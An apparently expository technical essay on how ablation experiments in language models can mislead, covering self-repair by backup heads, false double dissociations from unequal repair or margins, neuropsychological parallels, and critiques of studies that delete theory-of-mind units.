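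Ahmad and colleagues seem to be right that the response is gradual, even according to Gong and colleagues' data. Gong and colleagues also reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter, and the average further loss from ablating a single backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold at which the backups switch on. But a gradual response need not be a release of opposition. Taken together, these heads favoured the right name before the removal and favoured it more afterwards.

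The two papers differ most clearly on one backup head in layer 10. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found that it barely responded, with a slope of −0.012 and a standard error of 0.007. These results could both be correct because the experiments differed. Gong and colleagues zeroed all three name movers and measured the head's direct contribution. Ahmad and colleagues shifted two name movers towards the opposite name, did not intervene on the third, and measured how far the margin fell when they swapped the backup's own output.

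The shift towards the opposite name may matter most. At full reversal the name movers copy the wrong name, and at the midpoint they carry a mixture of both, so a copied name is always present. If a backup head responds to the absence of a copied name, as Rushing and Nanda suspect, this intervention would hardly trigger it. A suppressing head would respond strongly, because it acts on whichever name the model currently favours. The slopes fit this explanation, since the copy-suppression head's slope was nearly three times that of the seven backup heads combined. The choice of intervention may therefore determine which kind of compensation a researcher finds.

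When a belief study finds no loss after ablating a head, the meaning of the result depends on the kind of compensation. If backups took over, the result shows that the model can do without the head. It is no evidence that the head was idle in the intact model, and it would be wrong to conclude that belief information doesn't pass through it. If suppression was released, the result correctly shows that the answers to these questions hardly depended on the head. The head may still carry information about belief, and its contribution could decide the answer on questions where the suppressors are less active.

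Real cases can be mixtures. On the IOI task, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the rise in the later heads' contributions to the two suppressing heads. Gong and colleagues found a rise of 2.3 logits, and 39% of that is about 0.9. The name movers' net contribution would then be roughly 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6 logits, which is well below their direct effect of 2.52 but nearly six times the 0.28 that an ordinary ablation shows. This is a rough estimate that combines two different experiments.

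## How ablation makes a deficit look selective when it is not

Compensation can also make a deficit look selective when the ablated component serves both tasks equally. This happens when the rest of the network compensates better on one task than on the other.

### Unequal repair

In an invented example, components $X$ and $Y$ each add 2 logits to the margin on both false-belief and false-photograph questions. The rest of the network subtracts 2.5 from each margin, so the intact margin is 1.5 on both tasks. If an experimenter removes $X$, later components restore 1.8 on photograph questions and nothing on belief questions. Removing $Y$ has the opposite effect, with 1.8 restored on belief questions and nothing on photograph questions. The accuracies are based on margins that vary between items with a standard deviation of 1.

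| Component removed | Belief margin | Photograph margin | Belief accuracy | Photograph accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 93% | 93% |
| $X$ | −0.5 | 1.3 | 31% | 90% |
| $Y$ | 1.3 | −0.5 | 90% | 31% |

In the intact network, $X$ and $Y$ contribute the same amount to both tasks, and without repair, ablating either would have lowered both scores to 31%. With repair, the results look like a textbook double dissociation, and a researcher would conclude that $X$ serves belief and $Y$ serves photographs.

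Real repair could be this uneven if it depends on the kind of answer a question needs. The backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names. If the control question asks for a name and the belief question asks for a place, heads like these could compensate for the ablation on the control question but not on the belief question.

Normalisation can also repair two tasks unequally, even if no component responds to the ablation, because it enlarges whatever margin is left. Take a head that adds 0.5 to both margins, a belief margin of 2, a control margin of 10, and a ratio of 1.05 on both tasks. Removing the head gives

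$$1.05\,(2 - 0.5) = 1.575, \qquad 1.05\,(10 - 0.5) = 9.975.$$

For the same contribution, the loss is 0.425 on the belief question, 17 times the 0.025 loss on the control. Rescaling never changes the margin's sign, so this misleads only researchers who compare changes in the margin.

### Unequal margins

An ablation can produce a false selective deficit even without compensation. Suppose it lowers the margin on every question by exactly 1 logit. The model now gets a belief question wrong if its margin falls from 0.5 to −0.5, but still gets a control question right if its margin falls from 3 to 2. If margins again vary with a standard deviation of 1 around these values, belief accuracy falls from 69% to 31% and control accuracy from 99.9% to 97.7%.

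Using probabilities instead of accuracy doesn't solve this. With two possible answers, the probability of the correct one falls from 62% to 38% on the belief question (24 percentage points) and from 95% to 88% on the control (7 points).

Choosing tasks on which the intact model is equally accurate doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose the margins are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on one task, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3 on another. The intact model's accuracy is 97.7% on both. If ablation lowers every margin by 1 logit, accuracy falls to 84% on the first task and 95% on the second.

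Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, shows the same effect in small networks. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on two kinds of item, regular ones that follow a shared rule and irregular ones that don't. By the end of training, the outputs for regular items were further from the threshold between a correct and an incorrect response. When he removed connections at random, the items nearest the threshold tended to fail first, so performance fell more on the irregular items even though no part of the network was reserved for either kind.

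More training on one kind of item can reverse the pattern. An earlier simulation by Marchman found irregular verbs more robust to damage than regular ones, and Bullinaria traces this to her training schedule, which presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. Language models have probably been trained on many more stories like the one about Sally's sandwich than stories about outdated photographs, so their margins on the two could differ for reasons unrelated to reasoning about minds.

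Psychologists call this a scaling problem, because equal changes in an underlying ability need not produce equal changes in test scores. Dunn and Kirsner argue in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (1988) that a single process can mimic a double dissociation as well as a single one. They returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003).

Even a double dissociation doesn't fully rule out difficulty as the explanation, because which task is harder can depend on the amount of damage. Suppose the margins on the belief and control tasks both average 2 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for belief and 2 for the control. Two ablations lower every margin on both tasks, one by 1 logit and the other by 3.

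| Loss on every item | Belief accuracy | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% | 84% |
| 1 | 98% | 69% |
| 3 | 2% | 31% |

The mild ablation mainly harms the control task, because some control items already had small margins. The severe ablation mainly harms the belief task, because the margins of nearly all belief items cross zero together. Bullinaria calls such patterns resource artefacts. Researchers can recognise them because the mildly damaged network does better on both tasks than the severely damaged one. The dissociation between $X$ and $Y$ doesn't show this ordering, so a check for resource artefacts would not expose it.

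### Activity that no input produces

An ablation can also do damage by giving later components a combination of signals they never receive in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a geometrical example to show how easily this happens. Suppose that a network's normal activity, described by two numbers, always lies within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the first number of one normal state, $(r, 0)$, with the second number of another, $(0, r)$, gives $(r, r)$. This state is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the origin and so outside the circle, even though each number is within its normal range.

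They also found that three common kinds of intervention moved real models' activity away from its normal distribution. This shift can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. They think whether that matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

General damage can look selective because it tends to affect the harder task first. Suppose an ablation disturbs later processing so that each step fails 10% of the time, whatever the task. The model then answers a two-step control question correctly 0.9² = 81% of the time and a six-step belief question correctly 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time.

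How researchers select units may add to the imbalance. If they choose units that are much more active in belief stories than in photograph stories, zeroing them changes activations more in the belief stories. For example, zeroing a unit that averages 5 in belief stories and 1 in photograph stories lowers its average by 5 in the first condition and by 1 in the second. Later components may then receive more abnormal input on the task where researchers expect a deficit. This is in addition to the bias that zeroing can introduce between false-belief and true-belief stories.

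In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether interventions can work through pathways that a model never uses naturally. They planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew the right answer in advance. Each configuration had 24 added units, with thresholds just above the highest value any test prompt produced, so the units did nothing on normal prompts but could fire when an intervention pushed the model's activity too far. The models chose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". The interventions moved internal values towards those from another prompt. Liu and Chen also switched the planted units off to see which results depended on them.

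Distributed alignment search, one of the methods they tested, looks for a direction in the model's activity that changes the answer when its value is swapped. On the pronoun task, in models with the more easily detected kinds of planted pathway, those pathways supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of the search's successes. Two common measures of how far an intervention had moved the activity from normal did worse than guessing, in every model, at identifying which successes on this task depended on a planted pathway.

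This shows that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on the verb task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the most obvious directions. Their check can also miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is abnormal. And because they swapped values instead of deleting them, these rates don't measure how often an ablation would activate an unused pathway. If an ablation activated one that favoured the wrong answer only on belief questions, the result would look like a selective loss of belief reasoning.

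### Silenced and destroyed brain areas

Neuroscientists have run into a similar problem in animals. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared temporary silencing with permanent lesions of the same brain areas. Silencing the motor cortex of rats disrupted a movement they had learned, and silencing a forebrain area in songbirds disrupted their song. But both skills came back on their own after the lesions. If the areas supplied the skills, lesions should have been at least as harmful as temporary silencing.

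According to *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, the deficit in the songbirds came from a second area, downstream of the silenced one. Losing its usual input disturbed that area's activity, and the song recovered once the area had adjusted. The adjustment took time, which fits a caveat from the study, quoted by Neurocritic (2015) in *This week in neuroblunders*, that some of the first songs after the permanent lesions were badly degraded too.

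Recovery alone wouldn't have shown that the effect was indirect, because another area could have taken over the lost function. In the songbirds, the evidence about the downstream area makes an indirect effect the better explanation. It is less clear which explanation accounts for the rats' recovery.

An ablation in a language model resembles the temporary silencing, because later components never adapt to the missing input. Suppose a head supplies a constant signal that a later belief component needs in order to work, but that photograph questions don't require. Removing the head destroys performance on belief questions and spares photograph questions. That deficit is selective, and the later component may really be specialised for belief. But the head carried no information about belief, so a researcher who calls it a belief head attributes the specialisation to the wrong component.

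### When the control task improves

Repair sometimes restores more than the ablated component contributed, as it did in the smallest Pythia models. If this happens on the control task, it widens the gap between the tasks. Suppose the margins on belief and control questions each average 1 logit, with a standard deviation of 1, and a head adds 1 logit to both. After its removal, later components restore 0.6 logits on belief questions and 1.4 on control questions, so the average belief margin falls by 0.4 and the average control margin rises by 0.4.

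| Task | Margin before | Margin after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 1.0 | 0.6 | 84.1% | 72.6% |
| Control | 1.0 | 1.4 | 84.1% | 91.9% |

The difference between the tasks goes from zero to 19.3 percentage points, but only 11.5 of those points come from a loss on the belief task. Reporting only the difference would considerably overstate the deficit. A researcher could also conclude from the improved control score that the head normally interferes with the control task, when it actually helps.

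An ablation can also raise one score and lower another by biasing the model towards a particular answer. In the story about Tom's keys, "bowl" is correct for the belief question and "drawer" for the question about reality. Suppose both margins average 2 logits, with a standard deviation of 1. An ablation that shifts the model by 3 logits towards "drawer" lowers accuracy on the belief question from 98% to 16% and raises accuracy on the question about reality to almost 100%. Another ablation, which shifts the model by 3 logits towards "bowl", does the reverse. Together they produce a complete double dissociation, although they changed only the model's bias between two words. Dunn and Kirsner warned that a single process can mimic a double dissociation, and this is one way it can happen.

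They proposed a stricter criterion, reversed association, which requires the two scores to change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. Kadlec and van Rooij, who build on this framework, explain that this pattern is enough to infer at least two processes. The inference assumes that more of a process always moves a given task's score in the same direction or leaves it unchanged.

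The criterion correctly rejects the word preference, where the two margins always move in opposite directions, and the resource artefact, where the two scores always fall together. But it accepts the false dissociation between $X$ and $Y$, because removing $X$ lowers both margins, while going from the network without $X$ to the network without $Y$ raises one and lowers the other. More than one thing does vary in that network, because repair is available on different tasks after different ablations. The criterion doesn't show whether the variation comes from the ablated components or from those that respond to the ablation.

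### Plaut's reading network

The best-known warning about double dissociations in artificial networks is Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). Plaut examined a network that pronounces written words by first working out their meaning. Damaging the network reproduced a contrast between two patients with reading disorders. By Bullinaria's account, one patient could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while the other could read 13% of abstract and 67% of concrete ones. The traditional conclusion would be that the brain has separate parts for the two kinds of word.

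Plaut's network had no such parts. It had learned 40 words, and its letter units fed a small hidden layer, which fed 98 units for features of meaning. Ten "clean-up" units and the meaning units formed a loop that turned an approximately correct meaning into the exact one. Removing connections between the letter units and the hidden layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words.

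McClelland and Lupyan explain why in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. Concrete and abstract words used the same system, but concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the loop and relied less on the direct path than abstract words did.

This case is less extreme than that of $X$ and $Y$, whose dissociation appears even though they contribute equally to both tasks. The two places that Plaut damaged did contribute to the two kinds of word in different degrees, so the dissociation reflected a real difference in the intact network, though it was not evidence of separate parts. Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the two places "modules".

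Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) note in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that even in Plaut's network, random damage to either place could produce either deficit. They repeated the experiment in a simpler network with only letter units and meaning units. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more.

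Malharin and colleagues count a double dissociation whenever at least one network shows a difference in each direction, however small. Some of their cases may therefore be chance variation. Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that apparent double dissociations in their own single-mechanism network were just the two tails of a bell curve. Someone who ablates many sets of units and reports the pair with the clearest contrast is likely to pick cases from such tails.

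Bullinaria adds that chance has more influence in small networks, where each unit supplies a large share of the output and removing a few can change the result in any direction. In his simulations, the double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew, leaving only single dissociations. Language models are far larger, but chance may still affect their ablation results, because a few components can dominate a particular task, as the name movers do in GPT-2 small.

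The kind of damage can matter as well as its location. McClelland and Lupyan trained one type of network to form regular and irregular past tenses. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular verbs right. When they instead hid the regular ending 60% of the time during training, it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular verbs right. The network learned with these handicaps, so this experiment is less like ablation than Plaut's, but it also produced opposite deficits in a single system.

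### Different fallback routes

A researcher who found the dissociation between $X$ and $Y$ could defend it by arguing that unequal repair is itself a difference between the tasks. If the network needs $X$ for belief questions but not for photograph questions, it doesn't handle the two in the same way.

The tasks do have different fallback routes, at least for the replacement value that the researcher used, and the ablation provides evidence of this. A developer who wants to delete $X$ to make the model smaller should therefore expect to lose performance on belief questions and keep it on photograph questions.

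But $X$ adds 2 logits to both tasks, so it doesn't follow that $X$ is specialised for belief. The later components treat the tasks differently, since they restore 1.8 logits on photograph questions when $X$ is removed and nothing on belief questions. If anything in this part of the network is specialised, it is those later components, which favour the photograph task after $X$ is removed.

Eye movement control in primates shows how a fallback route can hide what a brain area does. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion methods, describes two areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. If there were a kind of eye movement that only the frontal eye field could trigger, destroying that area would abolish this kind and spare the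 others, even though the area had contributed to all of them while intact.

The defence is weaker for the other sources of false selectivity. If the belief items had smaller margins, the result shows that the model had lower confidence on them. If a replacement value disturbed later processing, the result may show only that the belief task is easier to disrupt. Both are differences between the tasks, but neither requires the ablated component to have contributed more to one task than the other.

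In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater examines the effects of damaging a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically don't reveal a system's modules even when it has them. He concludes that researchers have to judge each link between a deficit and the structure of the mind on its merits, together with other evidence.

If we define a component as specialised for whatever the network can't do without it, its specialisation depends on what the rest of the network can do. $X$ is a belief component by this definition. But if someone deleted the later components that restore the photograph answers, $X$ would become equally necessary for both tasks and stop being a belief component, even though $X$ itself had not changed.

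## Experiments that delete social-reasoning units in language models

When Tsvilodub and colleagues zeroed the units whose responses to stories about mental states differed most from their responses to other stories, their 20 models did worse on theory-of-mind tests. But the models did nearly as badly when the researchers zeroed an equal number of units that responded almost identically to both kinds of story. How much of the loss is specific to reasoning about mental states depends on how the researchers chose both sets of units and on which abilities the tests require.

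### Choosing units with a localizer

Brain researchers use the term "functional localizer" for this kind of contrast between target stories that require an ability and control stories that don't. Tsvilodub and colleagues adapted four sets of materials from brain-imaging studies, one each on beliefs and desires, deception and irony, the motives of players in economic games, and intentions to cause harm. To get enough stimuli, they used GPT-5, which they did not test, to write 100 new stories for each of 14 conditions.

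They recorded every unit's activity at the last token before the answer. For each unit they then computed a t-statistic, $T$, which is the difference between its average activity on target and control stories divided by the uncertainty in that difference. Five of their eight localizers pool the stories of each type. The other three compare every kind of target story with every kind of control story and keep the smallest value:

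$$m_i = \min_{j,k}\, T\big(i,\, S_T^{(j)},\, S_C^{(k)}\big).$$

Here $i$ is the unit, $S_T^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th kind of target story and $S_C^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th kind of control. In the belief materials, the two kinds of target are false-belief and desire stories. The four kinds of control are outdated photographs and documents, descriptions of people, descriptions of animals and things, and stories about physical causes, which makes eight comparisons. A unit that responds to people in general might score well against photographs but not against descriptions of people, so its minimum would be low. Tsvilodub and colleagues kept the units with significant scores, up to 1% of the model's total. Using this stricter score made no credible difference to the effect of the ablations.

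A unit in this study is one coordinate of the residual stream at the output of a transformer block (an attention layer followed by an MLP layer). Zeroing a coordinate therefore erases everything the layers up to that point have added to it, while zeroing an attention head erases only that head's contribution.

Later layers can compensate by writing to a zeroed coordinate again. But the residual stream carries its contents forward, so a coordinate that distinguishes the stories after layer 20 will often still do so after layer 21. If the coordinate is on the list of ablated units at both layers, the second zeroing also erases whatever layer 21 restored. This kind of ablation may leave less room for repair than removing a single head, but may also cause more collateral damage.

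### The control ablation did most of the same damage

The estimates below average over all models and localizers. Positive numbers in the rows for a single loss mean that accuracy fell.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind loss | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Theory-of-mind loss beyond the control ablation's | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatics loss | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
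| Pragmatics loss beyond the control ablation's | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Loss on the two language benchmarks | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Pragmatics loss minus language loss | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

The numbers come from a beta regression, a statistical model for proportions such as accuracy. Beta regressions usually express effects in log-odds. If this one does, a loss of 0.25 would lower an accuracy of 75% to about 70%.

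The 0.06 in the second row is the difference between two losses, so the control ablation must have caused a loss of about 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19. On the same scale, that takes a model from 75% to about 71%. Deleting units that hardly distinguished the stories therefore produced roughly three quarters of the theory-of-mind loss. The remaining quarter is credibly above zero but amounts to little more than one percentage point.

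Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether pragmatics suffered more than language, but could not establish it because the interval in the last row includes zero. Their predictions don't include the same comparison for theory of mind. The estimated difference between theory of mind and language is 0.25 − 0.13 = 0.12, which is smaller than the difference between pragmatics and language. With only two language benchmarks, the uncertainty was bound to be large.

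The average also hides differences between localizers. Ablating the selected units damaged theory of mind and pragmatics credibly more than the control ablations did for only three of the eight localizers, and for one of those three the difference was marginal. The three were the pooled and strict belief localizers and the localizer based on economic games. But ablating the economic-games units also credibly lowered performance on the language benchmarks, so only the belief localizers came close to the full predicted pattern.

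### What the control units control for

Tsvilodub and colleagues built each control set from the non-significant units with the smallest absolute scores, taking as many as there were localized units. This selection rule doesn't match the two sets on layer, average activity, or how far zeroing the units moves the residual stream.

A unit can score near zero because it is always silent or because it is equally active on both kinds of story. Zeroing changes nothing in the silent unit and may change a lot in the active one. As an illustration, imagine 100 localized units with an activity of 2 each and 100 control units with an activity of 0.5 each. Zeroing the first set moves the stream by

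$$\sqrt{100 \times 2^2} = 20,$$

and zeroing the second moves it by 5. An extra loss of 0.06 would then be weak evidence that the localized units have anything to do with minds, because the disturbance was four times as large. If the control units were the more active ones, the comparison would instead understate the importance of the localized units.

Tsvilodub and colleagues list their use of zeroing as a limitation and note that alternatives exist. They also say this kind of ablation gives only coarse information about a model's organisation, and they recommend activation patching and similar methods for finding out what single units do.

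Compensation could have shifted the 0.06 difference in either direction. If later layers made up for half of what the localized units contributed and none of what the control units did, the underlying contributions would be 0.50 and 0.19, and compensation would have hidden most of a real difference. If they instead made up for half of the control units' contribution and none of the localized units', the figures would be 0.25 and 0.38, making the control units more important. This arithmetic is crude, but it shows that slightly uneven compensation could reverse a difference this small.

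The layers containing the localized units give some indication of how much repair was possible. Units from the belief materials were mostly in the middle and late layers, so several later layers could have compensated for their loss. The most strongly selected units from the deception and irony materials were concentrated in the last layers, where few later components could compensate. Ablating those units still did no more damage than the control ablation, a result that Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling and that compensation by later components is unlikely to explain.

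The answer format suggests a different explanation. In these materials, the model had to classify a remark as literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless. The correct answer was "ironic" or "deceitful" in the target stories and "literal" or "meaningless" in the controls. Just before the answer, the activity of units in the last layers may differ between the two sets of stories because the units help produce different words. Deleting them would then have little effect on tests whose answers are other words.

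Repair doesn't seem to have made the effect depend on model size either. Gupta and colleagues found much weaker repair in larger Pythia models on a name-copying task, so we would expect larger losses in larger models here. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible difference by size, but their intervals were wide. The interval for theory of mind, comparing large with medium-sized models, ran from −0.12 to 0.42.

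### Few of the tests were classic false-belief tests

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested each model only on data sets where it performed above chance when intact, 19 to 24 per model. This is sensible, because ablation can't remove an ability that a model doesn't show. But it changed what "theory of mind" meant in the ablation experiment. They used ToMi, a collection of stories in which somebody moves an object and somebody else may not know, for only six of the 20 models, and similar stories from the EPITOME battery for none. From OpenToM, a third collection about moved objects, they kept only the questions about a character's attitude and dropped those about where a character thinks the object is.

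Most of the remaining tests concern emotions, tactless remarks, social situations and likely motives. BigToM, which does test beliefs, is on every list. It pairs a false-belief story with a true-belief version, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always names the object's old location therefore gets no credit. But an ablation that only pushes the model towards one location also lowers the score, even if the model still registers what the character saw. On ToMi, where Tsvilodub and colleagues used only false-belief stories, a push towards the object's real location lowers the score and a push towards its old location raises it.

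Other evidence suggests why the classic tests dropped out. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 intact open models on 192 versions of stories about a moved object. The models chose the right location 56.4% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The best model scored 74.5%, and people scored about 82.7%. An ablation that destroyed all belief tracking would therefore lower the average model's accuracy in this sample by only 6.4 percentage points. Accuracy could fall somewhat further in a typical ablation study, because many of these models are smaller than the ones used in those studies, and accuracy rose by about 8 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

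Trott and colleagues also measured the log-odds of the old location against the new one. These were 1.5 lower on average when the character had watched the move. To see what this means for the margin, write $L_F$ for the log-odds in false-belief stories and $L_T$ for the log-odds in true-belief stories. The correct answer is the old location in the first case and the new one in the second, so the average margin is

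$$\frac{L_F + (-L_T)}{2} = \frac{1.5}{2} = 0.75.$$

With margins this small, a push of 1 logit towards the new location, without any loss of information, changes a margin of 0.75 to −0.25 on false-belief stories and to 1.75 on true-belief stories.

A single verb can shift the answer. Both people and models were more likely to choose the old location after "John thinks" than after "John looks in". A localizer that contrasts stories about beliefs with stories about photographs may pick up units that respond to verbs of thinking. Deleting those units would lower false-belief scores and raise true-belief scores, even though the model would lose no information about who saw what.

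### Entity tracking

The drop in entity tracking is harder to explain away. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested 13 of the models on 670 items in which the model must name the contents of one of several numbered boxes, a task with no characters or beliefs. For most localizers, including the belief and game localizers behind the main result, ablating the localized units hurt entity tracking more than theory of mind or pragmatics. Performance on analogies, such as finding the bird that corresponds to "jacket" in the category of clothing, fell less or showed a different pattern.

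Tsvilodub and colleagues infer that theory of mind and pragmatics may rely on shared machinery for tracking entities, along with machinery for social reasoning. An ablation that reduces performance most on the boxes task is evidence for the entity-tracking machinery, but it is less clear that this result leaves anything for the social-reasoning machinery to explain.

Unequal margins could have exaggerated the drop in performance on the box task. Each box item has as many answer options as there are boxes, so the right answer has to beat more competitors than in a two-way question, and a small disturbance is more likely to push one of them ahead. Compensation could also have exaggerated the drop if later layers have backups for social questions but not for boxes. The units would then contribute to both abilities, but deleting them would hurt performance more on boxes. Under both explanations,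 the units still contribute to a task that doesn't involve minds, so neither supports the claim that the units are specific to minds.

### Studies with few stories

Tsvilodub and colleagues built on *The LLM Language Network* (2025), in which AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues first adapted such localizers from brain imaging for ablation in language models. According to Jamaa and colleagues, that study found that ablating the units a language localizer picked out significantly impaired language tasks, while its results for mathematics and theory of mind were preliminary. Tsvilodub and colleagues say the study's theory-of-mind evidence is not strong and its data set is very small.

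A short calculation shows why the number of stories matters. Assume that a unit's average activity really does differ between belief and photograph stories, by one standard deviation. With $n$ stories of each kind, its t-statistic will be around

$$\sqrt{n/2}.$$

With ten stories, the genuine unit's t-statistic would be about 2.2. If nearly all the other units respond only to irrelevant features of the stories, the best 1% of them will exceed about 2.6 by luck. The genuine unit would then usually miss the list, and units that scored high by chance would fill it. With 100 stories, the genuine unit's t-statistic would be around 7, and it would easily make the list. However, more stories don't make the list more specific, because a unit that responds to some other consistent difference between the two kinds of story also gets a higher score.

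Jamaa and colleagues, two of whom had worked on *The LLM Language Network*, then ran a larger test with ten stories of each kind. They used 11 language models and five models that also process images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. In each model, they zeroed the 1% of units with the highest scores, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%, and repeated the random choice 15 times. On ToMi, OpenToM and FanToM (a set of questions about conversations between several characters), zeroing the highest-scoring units did not lower accuracy significantly more than zeroing the lowest-scoring or random units.

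A second localizer scored units by how much more strongly they responded to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic. Deleting the units it selected hurt performance on all three theory-of-mind collections more than deleting the belief localizer's units did. On a mathematics benchmark, deleting the arithmetic localizer's lowest-scoring units did significantly more damage than deleting its highest-scoring units or random ones. Zeroing a unit whose output is already near zero changes almost nothing, so the lowest-scoring units must have had sizeable outputs, perhaps large negative ones. They are therefore a poor baseline for the damage done by deleting units that don't matter.

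Compensation could have hidden a real belief network here if later layers made up for the loss of the belief units better than for the loss of random ones, which is possible when the belief units have backups. But the use of only ten stories and a weak baseline are simpler explanations for the null result. The damage from deleting the arithmetic units can also be explained without assuming that those units do social reasoning. In people, the brain network that this localizer targets responds to difficulty in many kinds of tasks, and false-belief questions are difficult for language models. A part of the model that helps with hard questions in general would be needed for both arithmetic and false-belief questions.

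The null result doesn't contradict the small positive one from Tsvilodub and colleagues. They used 20 models, ten times as many stories in each condition and about 20 data sets per model, and found a difference from the control ablation of only about one percentage point. A test with eleven models and three benchmarks could easily miss a difference that small. The two studies also differed in scoring, since Jamaa and colleagues scored the answer the model wrote, whereas Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the probabilities of the given options. A damaged model that has to write its answer can also lose points by not clearly choosing an option.

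Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied stories and looking inside the blocks instead of only at their outputs. Looking inside the blocks would also make compensation easier to study, because a head or an MLP neuron has its own direct effect, while a coordinate of the residual stream mixes contributions from many components.

### Changing weights instead of activity

In *How large language models encode theory-of-mind* (2025), Wu and colleagues instead looked for theory of mind in sparse patterns of parameters, the weights set during training. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, they found that social reasoning depends strongly on how a model represents word positions, especially through rotary positional encoding.

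Ablating a component's activity leaves its weights alone, whereas changing a weight alters how the component turns inputs into outputs, at every token of every prompt, until the weight is restored. Setting all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as zeroing its activity everywhere, but this is a special case. Changing one weight among thousands usually leaves the component active and makes it do something slightly different.

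Positional encoding shows how much such a change could matter. An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token and gives more weight to tokens with a higher score. Under rotary encoding, the model first rotates both vectors by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a single pair of coordinates, the score of a token $d$ positions back is

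$$|q|\,|k|\cos(\varphi + \theta d),$$

where $|q|$ and $|k|$ are the lengths of the two vectors, $\varphi$ is the angle between them before rotation and $\theta$ is a fixed rotation per token. With $\theta = 0.1$ and $\varphi = -1$, the score peaks ten tokens back. If a changed weight moves $\varphi$ to −2, the peak moves to 20 tokens back, and the score of the token ten positions back falls to 54% of its maximum. A real head adds up many such pairs with different rotations, so the effect is less simple, but the head may now collect information from the wrong part of the story.

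This would disturb the model's answer to the question about Tom's keys, but also its answer to a question about a bus schedule, or any other question that depends on a particular earlier sentence. The link to positional encoding therefore fits a general failure to find the relevant text at least as well as it fits a failure of social reasoning. Control questions that don't involve people but require the model to look equally far back would help separate the two explanations.

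Later components can compensate for a changed weight as they do for an ablation, but this is harder to measure. The self-repair formula uses the direct effect of removing a component's output, and changing a weight alters the output without removing it. An experimenter would have to record how the component's output changed at every position and calculate a direct effect from those changes.

Perturbing a weight also fits the neuropsychologists' assumption of subtractivity less well than ablation does, because one of the model's components then computes something that no part of the intact model computed. A wrong answer may come from this new behaviour rather than from the loss of the old one.

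### Choosing neurons by their estimated effect

Localizers select units by their responses, which only indirectly indicate whether the model needs those units. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) instead selects MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, and the impairments it reports look far more selective.

They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly and have different answers. In a social example, a person takes credit for somebody's work and arouses anger, or helps with a flat tire and arouses gratitude. For each neuron, they estimated what would happen to the margin $M$ if its activity on one problem, $a(x)$, changed to its activity on the partner, $a(x')$:

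$$\text{score} = \big(a(x') - a(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes with the neuron's activity. This method, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of an interchange intervention on each neuron, for all neurons at once. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, set them to their activity on the partner problem, and measured the loss on each of the other 45 tasks.

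| Neurons selected for | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

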